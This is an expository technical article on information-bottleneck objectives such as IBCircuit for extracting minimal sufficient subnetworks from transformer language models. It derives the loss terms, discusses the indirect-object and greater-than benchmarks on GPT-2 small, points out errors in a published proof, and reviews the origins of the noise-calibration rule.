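# Information-bottleneck objectives for extracting minimal sufficient subnetworks from transformer language models

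## What a subnetwork, mutual information and the bottleneck are

An information-bottleneck method for language models finds which parts of a trained model produce a given behaviour. It adds adjustable random noise to the parts and trains the noise levels towards two opposing goals, keeping the model's output the same and letting as little information as possible through the noise. The parts that end up nearly noise-free form the *subnetwork*, which most of the literature calls a circuit. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) developed this method for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in *IBCircuit*. People want such subnetworks because a few dozen parts are easier to study than a whole model, and knowing which parts matter may help in predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar input or in repairing a fault. Bian and colleagues objected that many older methods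 intervene on one part at a time, although the parts work together, and need specially built contrast prompts (altered prompts that call for a different answer) for every new task.

### The model as a graph of components

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for coming next. A fixed formula, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, a transformer keeps one long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers influence one another only through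 what they write to it and read from it.

Attention heads and MLP layers read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up, so disturbing one head leaves the outputs of the others in that layer unchanged. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

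These parts are the nodes of a graph. Each part's input is the sum of earlier parts' outputs, so one can also change a single term of that sum, which corresponds to an *edge* between two nodes. For example, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), MLP layer 10 affects the logits both directly and through layer 11, and one can replace only its direct contribution to the logits while layer 11 still receives the original output. A *component* is anything that one can noise or remove on its own, whether a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or an edge. Edges are by far the most numerous of the components these methods usually gate. Bian and colleagues count 2,235,025 of them in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

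To test whether a subnetwork is enough to produce a behaviour, the experimenter overwrites every other component's activations (the numbers it outputs) with zeros, an average, noise or values from another prompt. This is called *replacement*, or ablation. The activations are overwritten rather than removed because later components take as input a sum that includes them. The subnetwork's *sufficiency*, or faithfulness, is how well the model still shows the behaviour after replacement.

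The choice of replacement affects whether a subnetwork appears sufficient. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first replaced activations with zeros and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They switched to average activations over prompts with unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who and kept the grammar. A claim that a subnetwork is sufficient is therefore always relative to a set of prompts, a replacement and a measure of the output.

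Bian and colleagues write the search for a subnetwork as a constrained minimisation:

minimise over C: E[ D( p_G(y|x) ‖ p_C(y|x, x̃) ) ], subject to 1 − |C|/|G| > c

G is the full set of components and C is the subset to keep. The function D measures how far the subnetwork's output distribution is from the full model's, x is the ordinary flow of activations, and x̃ is the distorted flow that the components outside C receive. The constraint requires that more than a fraction c of the components be left out of C. There are too many subsets to try them all, since 144 heads alone give about 2 × 10^43. Using noise levels avoids this search because they vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust all of them at once.

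### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The training loss needs two measures that build on entropy: KL divergence, for how far the noised output has moved, and mutual information, for how much information remains after the noise is added.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is one bit. If a model gives the name Mary a probability of 0.9 and the name John 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 nats. If the model is certain of Mary, the entropy is zero.

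The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the full model assigns probability 0.9 to Mary and 0.1 to John, and after noise is added it assigns 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters.

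*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

Let X be a fair coin and Z a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. The entropy of Z is 0.693 nats. Once X is known, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the copy is wrong, which has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The mutual information is therefore 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A perfect copy would share 0.693 nats with X, and a copy that is wrong half the time would share none. The bottleneck method uses noise in this way to control mutual information.

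The same 0.368 turned up in the divergence example, and not by luck. Mutual information is also the average, over the values of X, of the divergence between what Z looks like given X and what Z looks like overall:

I(X;Z) = E_x[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) ]

In the coin example, the two values of Z have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 (in either order) when X is known, and 0.5 each when it isn't. This form matters in practice because the overall distribution p(z) can't feasibly be computed for a large model. One can replace it with a fixed noise distribution, which gives a bound on the mutual information instead of its exact value.

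Mutual information obeys the *data processing inequality*, which means that no later step can restore information that an earlier step lost. Copying the noisy copy again with the same one-in-ten error reduces the information shared with the original from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. The inequality applies to chains, where each stage depends only on the stage before. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, point out that layers with skip connections do not necessarily form such a chain, and the residual stream is a skip connection running the length of the model. Noise on one head blocks the route through that head, but the same information may arrive through another, which is a good reason to set all the noise levels together.

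### Minimal sufficiency and the bottleneck

Let X be an input, Y the thing to predict from it, and Z a representation, which is anything computed from X, possibly with noise. Achille and Soatto define Z as *sufficient* for Y when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which means that Z keeps all the information X has about Y. Z is *minimal* when it has the smallest I(X;Z) of all sufficient representations.

In a simple example, one fair coin decides which of two names correctly completes a prompt, and a second, independent coin decides whether the prompt mentions a drink or a book. The prompt X then has an entropy of 1.386 nats, of which the correct name, Y, accounts for 0.693. Both the whole prompt and the name alone are sufficient representations, but only the name is minimal. Achille and Soatto would call the object a *nuisance*, something that affects the input but has no bearing on the task. They prove that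 a sufficient representation Z can contain at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) nats about any nuisance. This limit is zero for the name alone and 0.693 nats for the whole prompt, which is exactly the information it contains about the object. Minimal sufficient representations are not unique, since any reversible recoding of one is another.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the trade-off between the two properties into an optimisation problem. Their example was speech, where a transcript needs far less information than the sound wave and still preserves the words. Compression alone cannot tell which details are safe to drop. A second variable can, and in this case it is the transcript. In the form now common in deep learning, the *information bottleneck* is the problem

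minimise −I(Y;Z) + β I(X;Z)

over the possible ways of computing Z from X. The first term rewards relevant information, the second charges for all information, and the trade-off coefficient β sets the price.

Papers differ on which term β multiplies. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), so a large β gave a detailed representation and β = 0 grouped all inputs together. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, applied β to I(X;Z) instead, a change that *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) notes in its comparison of such objectives. Dividing the older expression by its β gives the newer one with coefficient 1/β, so the solutions are the same, but a large β favours detail in the older convention and compression in the newer one. Bian and colleagues use the newer convention, writing the coefficient as β in their derivation and α in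 their experiments.

The two-coin prompts show what β does. Each of the last three columns gives the value of the objective, and lower is better.

| Z contains | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole prompt | 0.693 | 1.386 | −0.693 | 0 | 2.079 |
| the name | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | −0.347 | 0.693 |
| the name, wrong one time in ten | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.368 | −0.184 | 0.368 |
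| the object | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.347 | 1.386 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0 the whole prompt and the name score equally, because there is no penalty on information. Any positive β makes the name score higher, which is what Achille and Soatto mean when they say that the limit β → 0 yields the minimal sufficient representation. As β grows, the penalty eventually exceeds the reward, and the best Z contains nothing.

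No value of β makes the noisy copy of the name the single best choice. Keeping the exact name is best when β is below 1, and keeping nothing is best when β is above 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that whenever Y is a function of X, varying β does not recover the range of compromises between prediction and compression. The same holds approximately when Y is nearly a function of X. How far this applies to language models depends on the choice of Y, because the model's vector of probabilities is a function of the prompt but a token drawn at random from those probabilities is not. With either choice, the exact theory does not guarantee that raising β slowly will remove components one at a time.

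Trained networks can show a similar sudden drop in performance at a different β. Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a bottleneck, and its error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. Beyond that point, the bottleneck let through less than 3.3 bits (2.3 nats) about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart. The classifier did best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where their upper bound on the information was 10 to 100 bits. The threshold of 0.01 is a hundred times lower than the one in the table, so there is little point in reusing a value of β from one set-up in another.

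To find subnetworks, Bian and colleagues put the model's computation graph G in the place of X and the circuit C in the place of Z:

minimise −I(Y;C) + β I(G;C)

The target Y is now the full model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Each component has a trained *gate weight* λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much of its activation passes through and how much noise replaces the rest.

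The bottleneck objective matches the definition of a circuit less closely than the notation suggests, because the objective penalizes information, measured in nats, while the definition counts components. A solution with a low information penalty could still leave many gates half open. IBCircuit selects the circuit in a separate step after training, keeping the components with the largest gate weights, up to a chosen number.

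### The two test behaviours

Researchers mostly test these methods on two behaviours of GPT-2 small. The first is *indirect object identification*. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that the second clause does not repeat. The metric is the *logit difference*, the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because other words can also follow the prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token and earlier analyses are available for comparison. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires more than a higher logit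 for the right name than for the other name.

In the second behaviour, *greater-than*, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. The metric is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. Hanna and colleagues found an average of 0.817 for the full model on 10,000 prompts. Because the prompt stops after "17", they had to choose years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens. GPT-2 stores a frequent year such as 1700 as one token.

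Neither metric measures the whole output. Adding the same amount to the logits of Mary and John does not change the logit difference, even though it shifts the rest of the distribution. A higher score also does not always mean a more faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), that lower the correct name's logit, and patching either raises the logit difference. They therefore judged a circuit by how close its logit difference came to the full model's 3.56. Bian and colleagues count a larger logit difference as better, but they also report the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs, which does not have this problem.

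Researchers found the circuits for both behaviours by hand, using *path patching*. Working back from the logits, they replaced a component's output along a chosen path with its value on a contrast prompt (three random names for the indirect-object task, a start year ending in 01 for greater-than) and kept the components whose replacement changed the metric most. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads and reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. The greater-than circuit has seven heads and four MLP layers (8 to 11) and scores 0.727, about 89% of the full model's score.

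The figure of 26 attention heads comes from the 2022 preprint. The abstract of the conference version (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) gives 28, still in seven classes, so papers that cite different head counts may well describe the same circuit.

Roughly, some heads in the indirect-object circuit detect a repeated name, a second group uses this to steer attention away from that name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output. In the greater-than circuit, heads pick up the start year and pass it to the MLP layers, which raise the probability of later years. When Hanna and colleagues ran the reverse test, giving contrast prompts to the circuit and ordinary prompts to the rest of the model, the score dropped to −0.366.

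Researchers often test automated methods against these circuits for want of a better reference, but the reference is incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers when they built their circuit, so it doesn't show which of those layers matter. Yet the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

### Where the method comes from

Tishby and colleagues could solve their problem exactly for small discrete variables. Alemi and colleagues replaced the two mutual informations with bounds that a neural network can optimise by gradient descent, which gave the *variational* information bottleneck. From about 2020, other researchers used the principle to explain trained models, by picking out the image regions behind a classification, and to find the parts of a graph that predict its label. IBCircuit builds on the work on graphs, since a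 transformer is also a graph. Bian and colleagues' argument that their objective discards irrelevant components follows an earlier proof about recognising subgraphs.

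## Writing the objective: matching the model's output against retained information

To make the objective −I(Y;C) + β I(G;C) trainable, Bian and colleagues replace both mutual informations with bounds and train the gate weights to minimise

(1/N) Σ KL( y⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖ y_C⁽ⁱ⁾ ) + β KL( p(C|G) ‖ r(C) )

N is the number of prompts, y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the full model's output distribution on prompt i, and y_C⁽ⁱ⁾ is its output distribution on the same prompt when noise is added to its activations. p(C|G) is the distribution of the noised activations given the clean ones, and r(C) is the *prior*, a fixed noise distribution. The average over prompts is the *output term*, and the part that β multiplies is the *information term*. The IBCircuit paper states the two bounds without deriving them, but the derivations are short and show what each term measures.

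### What G and C stand for

In this objective, G has to stand for the clean activations that the model produces on a prompt, and C for those activations after noise is applied. Both vary from prompt to prompt, while the gate weights, one λ per component, are the same for every prompt. If C were only the list of kept heads, it would also be the same for every prompt, and both mutual information terms would be zero because a constant has no mutual information with any variable.

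The model computes the clean activations G deterministically from the prompt X, and the noise does not depend on X. Therefore I(G;C) = I(X;C), which means the noised activations C retain as much information about the prompt as about the clean activations.

Without noise, this quantity would be useless for comparing components. An activation is a long vector of real numbers, and two different prompts will almost never produce the same one. Nearly every component's activation would therefore identify the prompt completely, however little of it the later layers used. With 100 equally likely prompts, each of these components would score log 100, or 4.61 nats. Murphy (2026) gives the same reason for adding noise to the attention heads of an image model in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, which says that "information" has little operational meaning in a network whose activations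 are single fixed values.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) used noise gates to explain image classifiers. Its recommended version fits a new set of gates to each image and produces a heatmap for that image. Here, by contrast, all prompts share one set of gates, so each gate has to suit the average prompt. Suppose that closing a head raises the output divergence by 1 nat on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the others. Closing it raises the average divergence by only 0.1 nats, while keeping it open adds to the information term on every prompt. Minimising the loss therefore favours heads that matter throughout the set of prompts, so the choice of prompts is part of the definition of the behaviour.

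### Deriving the output term

Let Y be a token that one draws from the full model's output distribution. By definition,

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

Here H(Y) covers all the prompts together. Computing H(Y|C) would require p(y|c), the best possible prediction of Y from those activations. What one has instead is the prediction q(y|c) that the model itself makes when its later layers run on the noised activations. Predicting with q instead of p costs extra on average, and the extra cost is a KL divergence:

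E[ −log q(y|c) ] = H(Y|C) + E[ KL( p(y|c) ‖ q(y|c) ) ]

The divergence can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at least H(Y|C). Replacing H(Y|C) with the left-hand side gives a lower bound on I(Y;C).

On any one prompt, the draw of Y and the noise are independent. The average of −log q on prompt i is then the cross-entropy between the two output distributions, which splits into H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) + KL(y⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖ y_C⁽ⁱ⁾). Averaging over the prompts gives

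I(Y;C) ≥ H(Y) − (1/N) Σ [ KL( y⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖ y_C⁽ⁱ⁾ ) + H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

Bian and colleagues print this bound without H(Y):

I(Y;C) ≥ −(1/N) Σ [ KL( y⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖ y_C⁽ⁱ⁾ ) + H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) ]

The entropy of a token is never negative, so dropping it leaves a true statement. The terms inside the sum are never negative either, so the right-hand side is never above zero. Mutual information is never below zero, so the printed bound holds for every possible subnetwork and can't distinguish a good one from a bad one.

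Suppose the answer is Mary on half the prompts and John on the other half, so H(Y) = 0.693 nats. The table gives both versions of the bound for a full model that assigns the right name a probability of 1 and for one that assigns it a probability of 0.9.

| Full model's probability for the right name | Average KL | Bound with H(Y) | Bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.593 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.268 | −0.425 |
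| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.693 |

In the last row, the noised model gives each name a probability of one half on every prompt. Its output contains no information about the answer, and the bound with H(Y) is correctly zero.

The omission does no harm in training. Neither H(Y) nor the entropies H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) depend on the gates, so the gradient is the same with or without them, and Bian and colleagues drop H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) from the loss as well. It matters only to someone who wants to read the loss as an amount of information. For that purpose the version with H(Y) is much better, because H(Y) minus the average of H(y⁽ⁱ⁾) is exactly I(X;Y), the information that the prompt carries about the output. Together with the data processing inequality this gives

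I(X;Y) − average KL ≤ I(Y;C) ≤ I(X;Y)

The noised activations C are sufficient when I(Y;C) = I(X;Y). The average KL is an upper bound, in nats, on how far I(Y;C) falls below I(X;Y), so the activations are sufficient when the average KL is zero.

The noised activations may lose less information than the KL. In the table's first row, the noised model gives the right name a probability of about 0.905. Its activations might still identify the name perfectly. If so, I(Y;C) is 0.693 and the missing 0.1 nats come from underconfident later layers. When Alemi and colleagues put a bottleneck in a classifier, they trained the layers that read the noisy representation, which tends to shrink this gap, whereas IBCircuit keeps the language model's weights fixed. Murphy objects to all bottlenecks added after training because they test a model under disturbances that were absent from its training, so he trains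 his image models with the noise in place.

For finding circuits, part of this gap seems desirable to me, because information that the later layers cannot use does not help explain what the model does. But the later layers may also incorrectly process a noised activation that they would have handled well in its clean form, and the output term does not distinguish the two cases.

The derivation also fixes the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, with the full model first. Suppose the full model gives the two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the noised model gives 0.999 and 0.001. The divergence is 0.367 nats, but it would be 0.100 nats if the two models' probabilities were swapped. The output term penalizes a subnetwork more for assigning almost no probability to a continuation that the full model assigns some probability than for the reverse.

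The bound requires that the noised output depend on the prompt only through C. When only attention heads are gated, the last token's embedding reaches the output without passing through any gate, so C must include it. In the indirect-object prompts, the last token is "to", which carries no information about the names.

### A target that includes the model's errors

Since Y is the full model's output, the subnetwork has to reproduce the model's mistakes too. On the 0.7% of indirect-object prompts where GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, the output term rewards a subnetwork for doing the same. The term also covers the whole vocabulary, so components that set the probabilities of other words affect the loss even if they don't affect which name is more likely.

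Schulz and colleagues take the correct label as Y. Their loss is the cross-entropy of the correct class plus β times an information term. The same derivation justifies this loss, but using the correct label as Y and using the model's output as Y can favour opposite subnetworks. This can happen on a prompt where Mary is correct but the full model gives Mary a probability of 0.1 and John 0.9.

| Subnetwork's output | KL from the full model | Cross-entropy with the correct name |
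|---|---|---|
| Mary 0.1, John 0.9 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Mary 0.9, John 0.1 | 1.758 | 0.105 |

When the model makes a mistake, a subnetwork that repeats it has a lower KL loss than one that corrects it, but a higher label loss. Only the subnetwork that repeats the mistake is useful for explaining why the model made it.

Schulz and colleagues saw this kind of effect in their image classifiers. After they fitted the gates, the classifier usually gave the target class a probability close to 1, which they took as a sign that the noise had removed only evidence against that class. This suits their purpose of finding which parts of an image support a classification, but it would be a drawback in GPT-2 small. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the correct name's logit, so gradient descent on a label loss would tend to close their gates. A loss that compares outputs with the full model's would tend to keep them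 open, because closing them would make the noised model more confident than the full model.

Matching the full model's output requires only a set of prompts, without labels or contrast prompts. However, labels let the experimenter choose which behaviour to explain, whereas the full model's output combines that behaviour with everything else that affects the next token.

A separate implementation leaves the choice open. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that includes a version of IBCircuit with the loss

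α L_task + β L_IB

CircuitKIT describes L_task as the term that preserves task performance under the masked model, but gives no formula for it. If L_task is the KL divergence from the full model's output, the loss has the same form as IBCircuit's. If it is a task score such as the logit difference, the loss rewards a subnetwork for exceeding the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, and a subnetwork that leaves out heads 10.7 and 11.10 could score better than one that includes them. The α here multiplies the task term, while the α in IBCircuit's experiments multiplies the information term, so a value of α from one can't be used directly in the other. Only the ratio of β to α affects which gate weights minimise the CircuitKIT loss.

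### Deriving the information term

The information term starts from the form of mutual information that averages a divergence:

I(G;C) = E_g[ KL( p(c|g) ‖ p(c) ) ]

The experimenter adds the noise and therefore knows p(c|g). To avoid computing p(c), one puts the prior r(c) in its place and splits the logarithm:

log( p(c|g) / r(c) ) = log( p(c|g) / p(c) ) + log( p(c) / r(c) )

Averaging both sides over g and c gives

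E_g[ KL( p(c|g) ‖ r(c) ) ] = I(G;C) + KL( p(c) ‖ r(c) )

The left-hand side exceeds the true information by the divergence between the real overall distribution and the prior, so it is an upper bound. Schulz and colleagues give this derivation, following Alemi and colleagues. For example, the noisy coin copy from the previous section shares 0.368 nats with the original. With a prior of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of one half each, the bound is 0.455 nats, and the extra 0.087 comes from the mismatch between the prior and the real distribution. Bian and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with each component's own mean and variance, which makes the divergence a simple formula in λ.

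Schulz and colleagues treat every element of the activation as independent in their prior. They acknowledge that this is generally false, but it can only make the estimate of retained information too high. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) places a bottleneck after one layer of a transformer to score the input tokens. It makes the same assumption and treats the overestimate as desirable, because the aim is to minimize the information.

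An upper bound supports conclusions in only one direction. If it is zero for some part of the activations, that part passes no information, and the noised model works without it. Schulz and colleagues note that the model may still use that part when there is no noise. A closed gate therefore shows that the model can work without a component, at least while the output stays the same, but not whether the intact model relies on it.

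A large value of the information term shows much less. As the noise on a component approaches zero, the divergence from a Gaussian prior grows without limit, while the true information about 100 equally likely prompts can't exceed 4.61 nats. For gates that are nearly open, it is safer to treat the information term as a penalty than as a measurement. Gradient descent will open a gate further only while each nat added to this overestimate lowers the output term by at least β nats.

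### Charging for the same information at every layer

With many gates, the prior assumes that the components are independent, and the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at the individual gates. This sum is still an upper bound on I(X;C), but it counts the same information again at each gate that passes it on. Suppose a head in layer 5 passes on one bit (0.693 nats) of information about which name is correct, and a head in layer 9 relays it. Each gate lets 0.693 nats through. Together, the two noised activations contain only 0.693 nats of information about the prompt, yet the sum is at least 1.386. The loss therefore penalizes a mechanism that passes a message through several heads more than one that sends it directly to the output, even when the model has only the longer route.

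Murphy adds up the same kind of penalty over all 36 heads of a small vision transformer and notes that this departs from the classical bottleneck with a single representation. He defends the sum as a limit on the total variety of updates that attention can pass on. To find out how much two heads U and V have in common, he computes

I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V)

For the two heads in the example, this is 0.693 + 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.693 nats, which is the amount the sum counts twice.

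His results suggest that the summed penalty works as a control despite the double counting. On a set of images from 100 classes, accuracy was 69.2% without attention and 78.2% for the ordinary model. Varying β moved the penalised models' accuracy across most of that range, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the total penalty. However, those models were trained with the penalty, so their messages could adapt to it, which is not possible in a language model that has already been trained.

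The double counting that makes the bound loose is useful here because it discourages duplicates. If two heads carry identical copies of the name, the exact I(G;C) is the same whether the subnetwork keeps one copy or both, so the exact objective doesn't favor the smaller subnetwork. With the sum, closing one of the two gates lowers the penalty by at least 0.693β, and the output stays the same if the later layers need only one copy.

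In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong et al. (2025) use one damping ratio for all the layers they target and bound the information at each. They say this guarantees that the discarded information is unnecessary at every targeted layer. Sharing a ratio makes sense for image regions because a patch keeps its place from layer to layer. Heads in different layers don't correspond in this way, so IBCircuit needs a separate gate for each head.

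### A limit on irrelevant information

Bian and colleagues also offer a proof that their objective discourages irrelevant information. Let G_s be a part of the clean activations that is statistically independent of Y. Let Ĝ be the full set of noised activations, and C what remains of it after one drops the noisy components. They claim that

I(G_s;C) ≤ I(G_s;Ĝ) ≤ I(G;Ĝ) − I(Y;Ĝ)

The right-hand side is the bottleneck objective for Ĝ with β = 1, so lowering the objective lowers the upper bound on irrelevant information. A corrected proof follows.

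1. Assume that Y and G_s affect Ĝ only through G, which is a Markov chain. The data processing inequality then gives I(G;Ĝ) ≥ I(Y,G_s;Ĝ).
2. The information about Y and G_s together splits into I(G_s;Ĝ) + I(Y;Ĝ|G_s).
3. Because G_s is independent of Y, knowing G_s alone does not help to predict Y, though it may help in combination with Ĝ. Hence I(Y;Ĝ|G_s) ≥ I(Y;Ĝ).
4. Combining these steps gives I(G_s;Ĝ) ≤ I(G;Ĝ) − I(Y;Ĝ).
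5. C is a part of Ĝ, so it can't contain more information about G_s than Ĝ does.

Two lines of the printed proof appear to contain slips. Equation 18 has I(G_s;G) where step 4 has I(G;Ĝ), which makes the inequality false. The two-coin prompts from the previous section provide a counterexample. Suppose Y is the name, G_s is the object, and no noise is added. The noised activations then contain all 0.693 nats about the object. With the term from step 4, the right-hand side is 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693, and the inequality holds with equality. With the printed term, the right-hand side is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, and the inequality fails. This looks like a copying error, because the last line of the proof has the correct term.

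Equation 19 splits I(G_ε,C;G_s), where G_ε denotes the noisy components, into I(C;G_s) + I(C;G_ε|G_s). The second term should be I(G_ε;G_s|C). The proof relies only on this term being nonnegative, which is true of both versions, so the conclusion still holds.

The Markov assumption is harmless, since the noise is independent of everything else. Independence between G_s and Y is much harder to satisfy, because Y is the full output distribution over the vocabulary and almost anything in a prompt shifts some word's probability a little. Whether the prompt mentions a drink or a book may not affect which name is correct, but it probably affects how likely "the" is to come next. A duplicate of relevant information isn't independent of Y, so the inequality doesn't limit redundant components, although the paper's stated aim is to exclude those as well.

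The guarantee also does not ensure that the model keeps relevant information. Under the Markov assumption, I(G;Ĝ) − I(Y;Ĝ) equals I(G;Ĝ|Y), which is never negative and is zero when every gate is closed. A model that passes no information therefore minimises the exact objective at β = 1. In the two-coin example, this model ties with the representation that contains only the name.

Bian and colleagues nevertheless set the coefficient to 1 when they gated attention heads, and they obtained useful circuits. This probably worked because their information term averages over the components, whereas the proof uses the sum. With 144 heads, a coefficient of 1 on the average is equivalent to 1/144, or about 0.007, on the sum, far below the β = 1 at which minimising the objective also minimises the upper bound on irrelevant information. Schulz and colleagues similarly scaled β relative to 1/k, where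 k is the number of elements in the layer's activations. They got their best overall results with β = 10/k. At 1000/k and above, the noise removed all the information and the probability of the correct class fell to zero.

The proof also assumes that C consists of noised activations, but when the final circuit is tested, the kept components run without noise. A head whose gate weight was 0.6 in training then passes on all its information, including irrelevant information that the noise had hidden, and the inequality no longer applies to it.

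### Training with only one term

Bian and colleagues tested whether the loss needs both terms by training one version without the information term and another without the output term. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by gate weight, kept 10% to 100% of them in ten-point steps, and compared each selection with the heads in circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, the version without the information term did slightly worse than the full loss, and the version without the output term did far worse. They describe these gaps in words, without a summary figure, and draw their conclusion only for this task.

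The poor result without the output term is unsurprising, because the loss then does not depend on the model's output. Training therefore pushes all the gates towards closed, and any differences between them reflect the statistics of the activations, not the behaviour.

The result without the information term is more surprising. With β = 0, the best solution is to open every gate, since the output then matches the full model's exactly, but a model with every gate open gives no ranking. The ranking must come from the course of training. Gates that strongly affect the output get large gradients and open quickly, while the others are still less open when training stops. This seems to be enough to recover most of the order. On this task, at least, the noise and the match to the model's output account for most of the success in finding the right heads, and the information term adds a modest improvement.

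## Calibrating the noise for each component

A gate replaces part of a component's activation with noise, so the noise has to suit the component. Closing the gate hardly changes anything if the noise is too weak, and disturbs the later layers by more than the loss of information alone would if it is too strong. Bian and colleagues use a noise rule from work on image classifiers, and their formula for the information a gate lets through resembles one from work on molecules. Their derivation of that formula starts correctly, but the final formula does not follow from it.

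### Earlier uses of the noise rule

Schulz and colleagues devised the rule to find which regions of an image a classifier relies on. They chose one layer of a trained network, early enough that each number still corresponded to a place in the image, and gave every number in that layer its own gate. Opening a gate increased the signal and reduced the noise. The network had not been trained to cope with noise, so the noised layer had to output values of roughly the usual size. The researchers therefore measured the mean and variance of each feature and drew the noise from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

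They tested the resulting heatmaps on 11,849 photographs in which a box marked the object. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. With the best β, this share was 62.0% for the ResNet-50 classifier and 59.3% for VGG-16, compared with 46.8% and 44.1% for the best earlier methods.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* applied the same rule to BERT, a transformer often fine-tuned to classify text. It fitted gates to the token vectors after one layer, usually the ninth of twelve, and ranked tokens by how much information passed through. Deleting the top-ranked 11% of tokens from film reviews lowered the probability of the target class by 0.229, against 0.090 for the better of two established methods. The noise method also did best on three of the other four test sets, but on news articles its drop of 0.029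 was smaller than those of the other two methods (0.033 and 0.036). The choice of layer mattered a good deal, and layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores.

A separate line of work looked for the part of a graph that predicts a property of the whole, such as the group of atoms behind a molecule's chemical behaviour. In *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a second neural network to estimate the mutual information, and alternated between updating that network and updating the subgraph. They did not use noise, because they thought it hard to find a reasonable prior for a random subgraph. Co-authors Tingyang Xu and Yu Rong later worked on IBCircuit.

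Yu, Cao and He (2021), in *Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck*, reported that the alternating scheme was unstable and could give degenerate results. They added noise to the graph, trained the noised graph to stay informative about the property, and then filtered out the noisy part to leave the subgraph. In their tests, this method found better subgraphs than existing methods. IBCircuit follows the same order of steps.

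Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning*, extended the noise method to pairs of molecules, since the part of a molecule that matters can depend on the solvent. Adding a noise bottleneck to a single molecule improved predictions, and taking the second molecule into account improved them further. Predictions were worst at β = 1, the largest penalty, which removed too much of the relevant structure. Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, combined the same noise rule with learned typical examples of each class. In a molecule that causes mutations, their method picked out the nitro group (NO₂) responsible, whereas an earlier method mostly highlighted ring structures.

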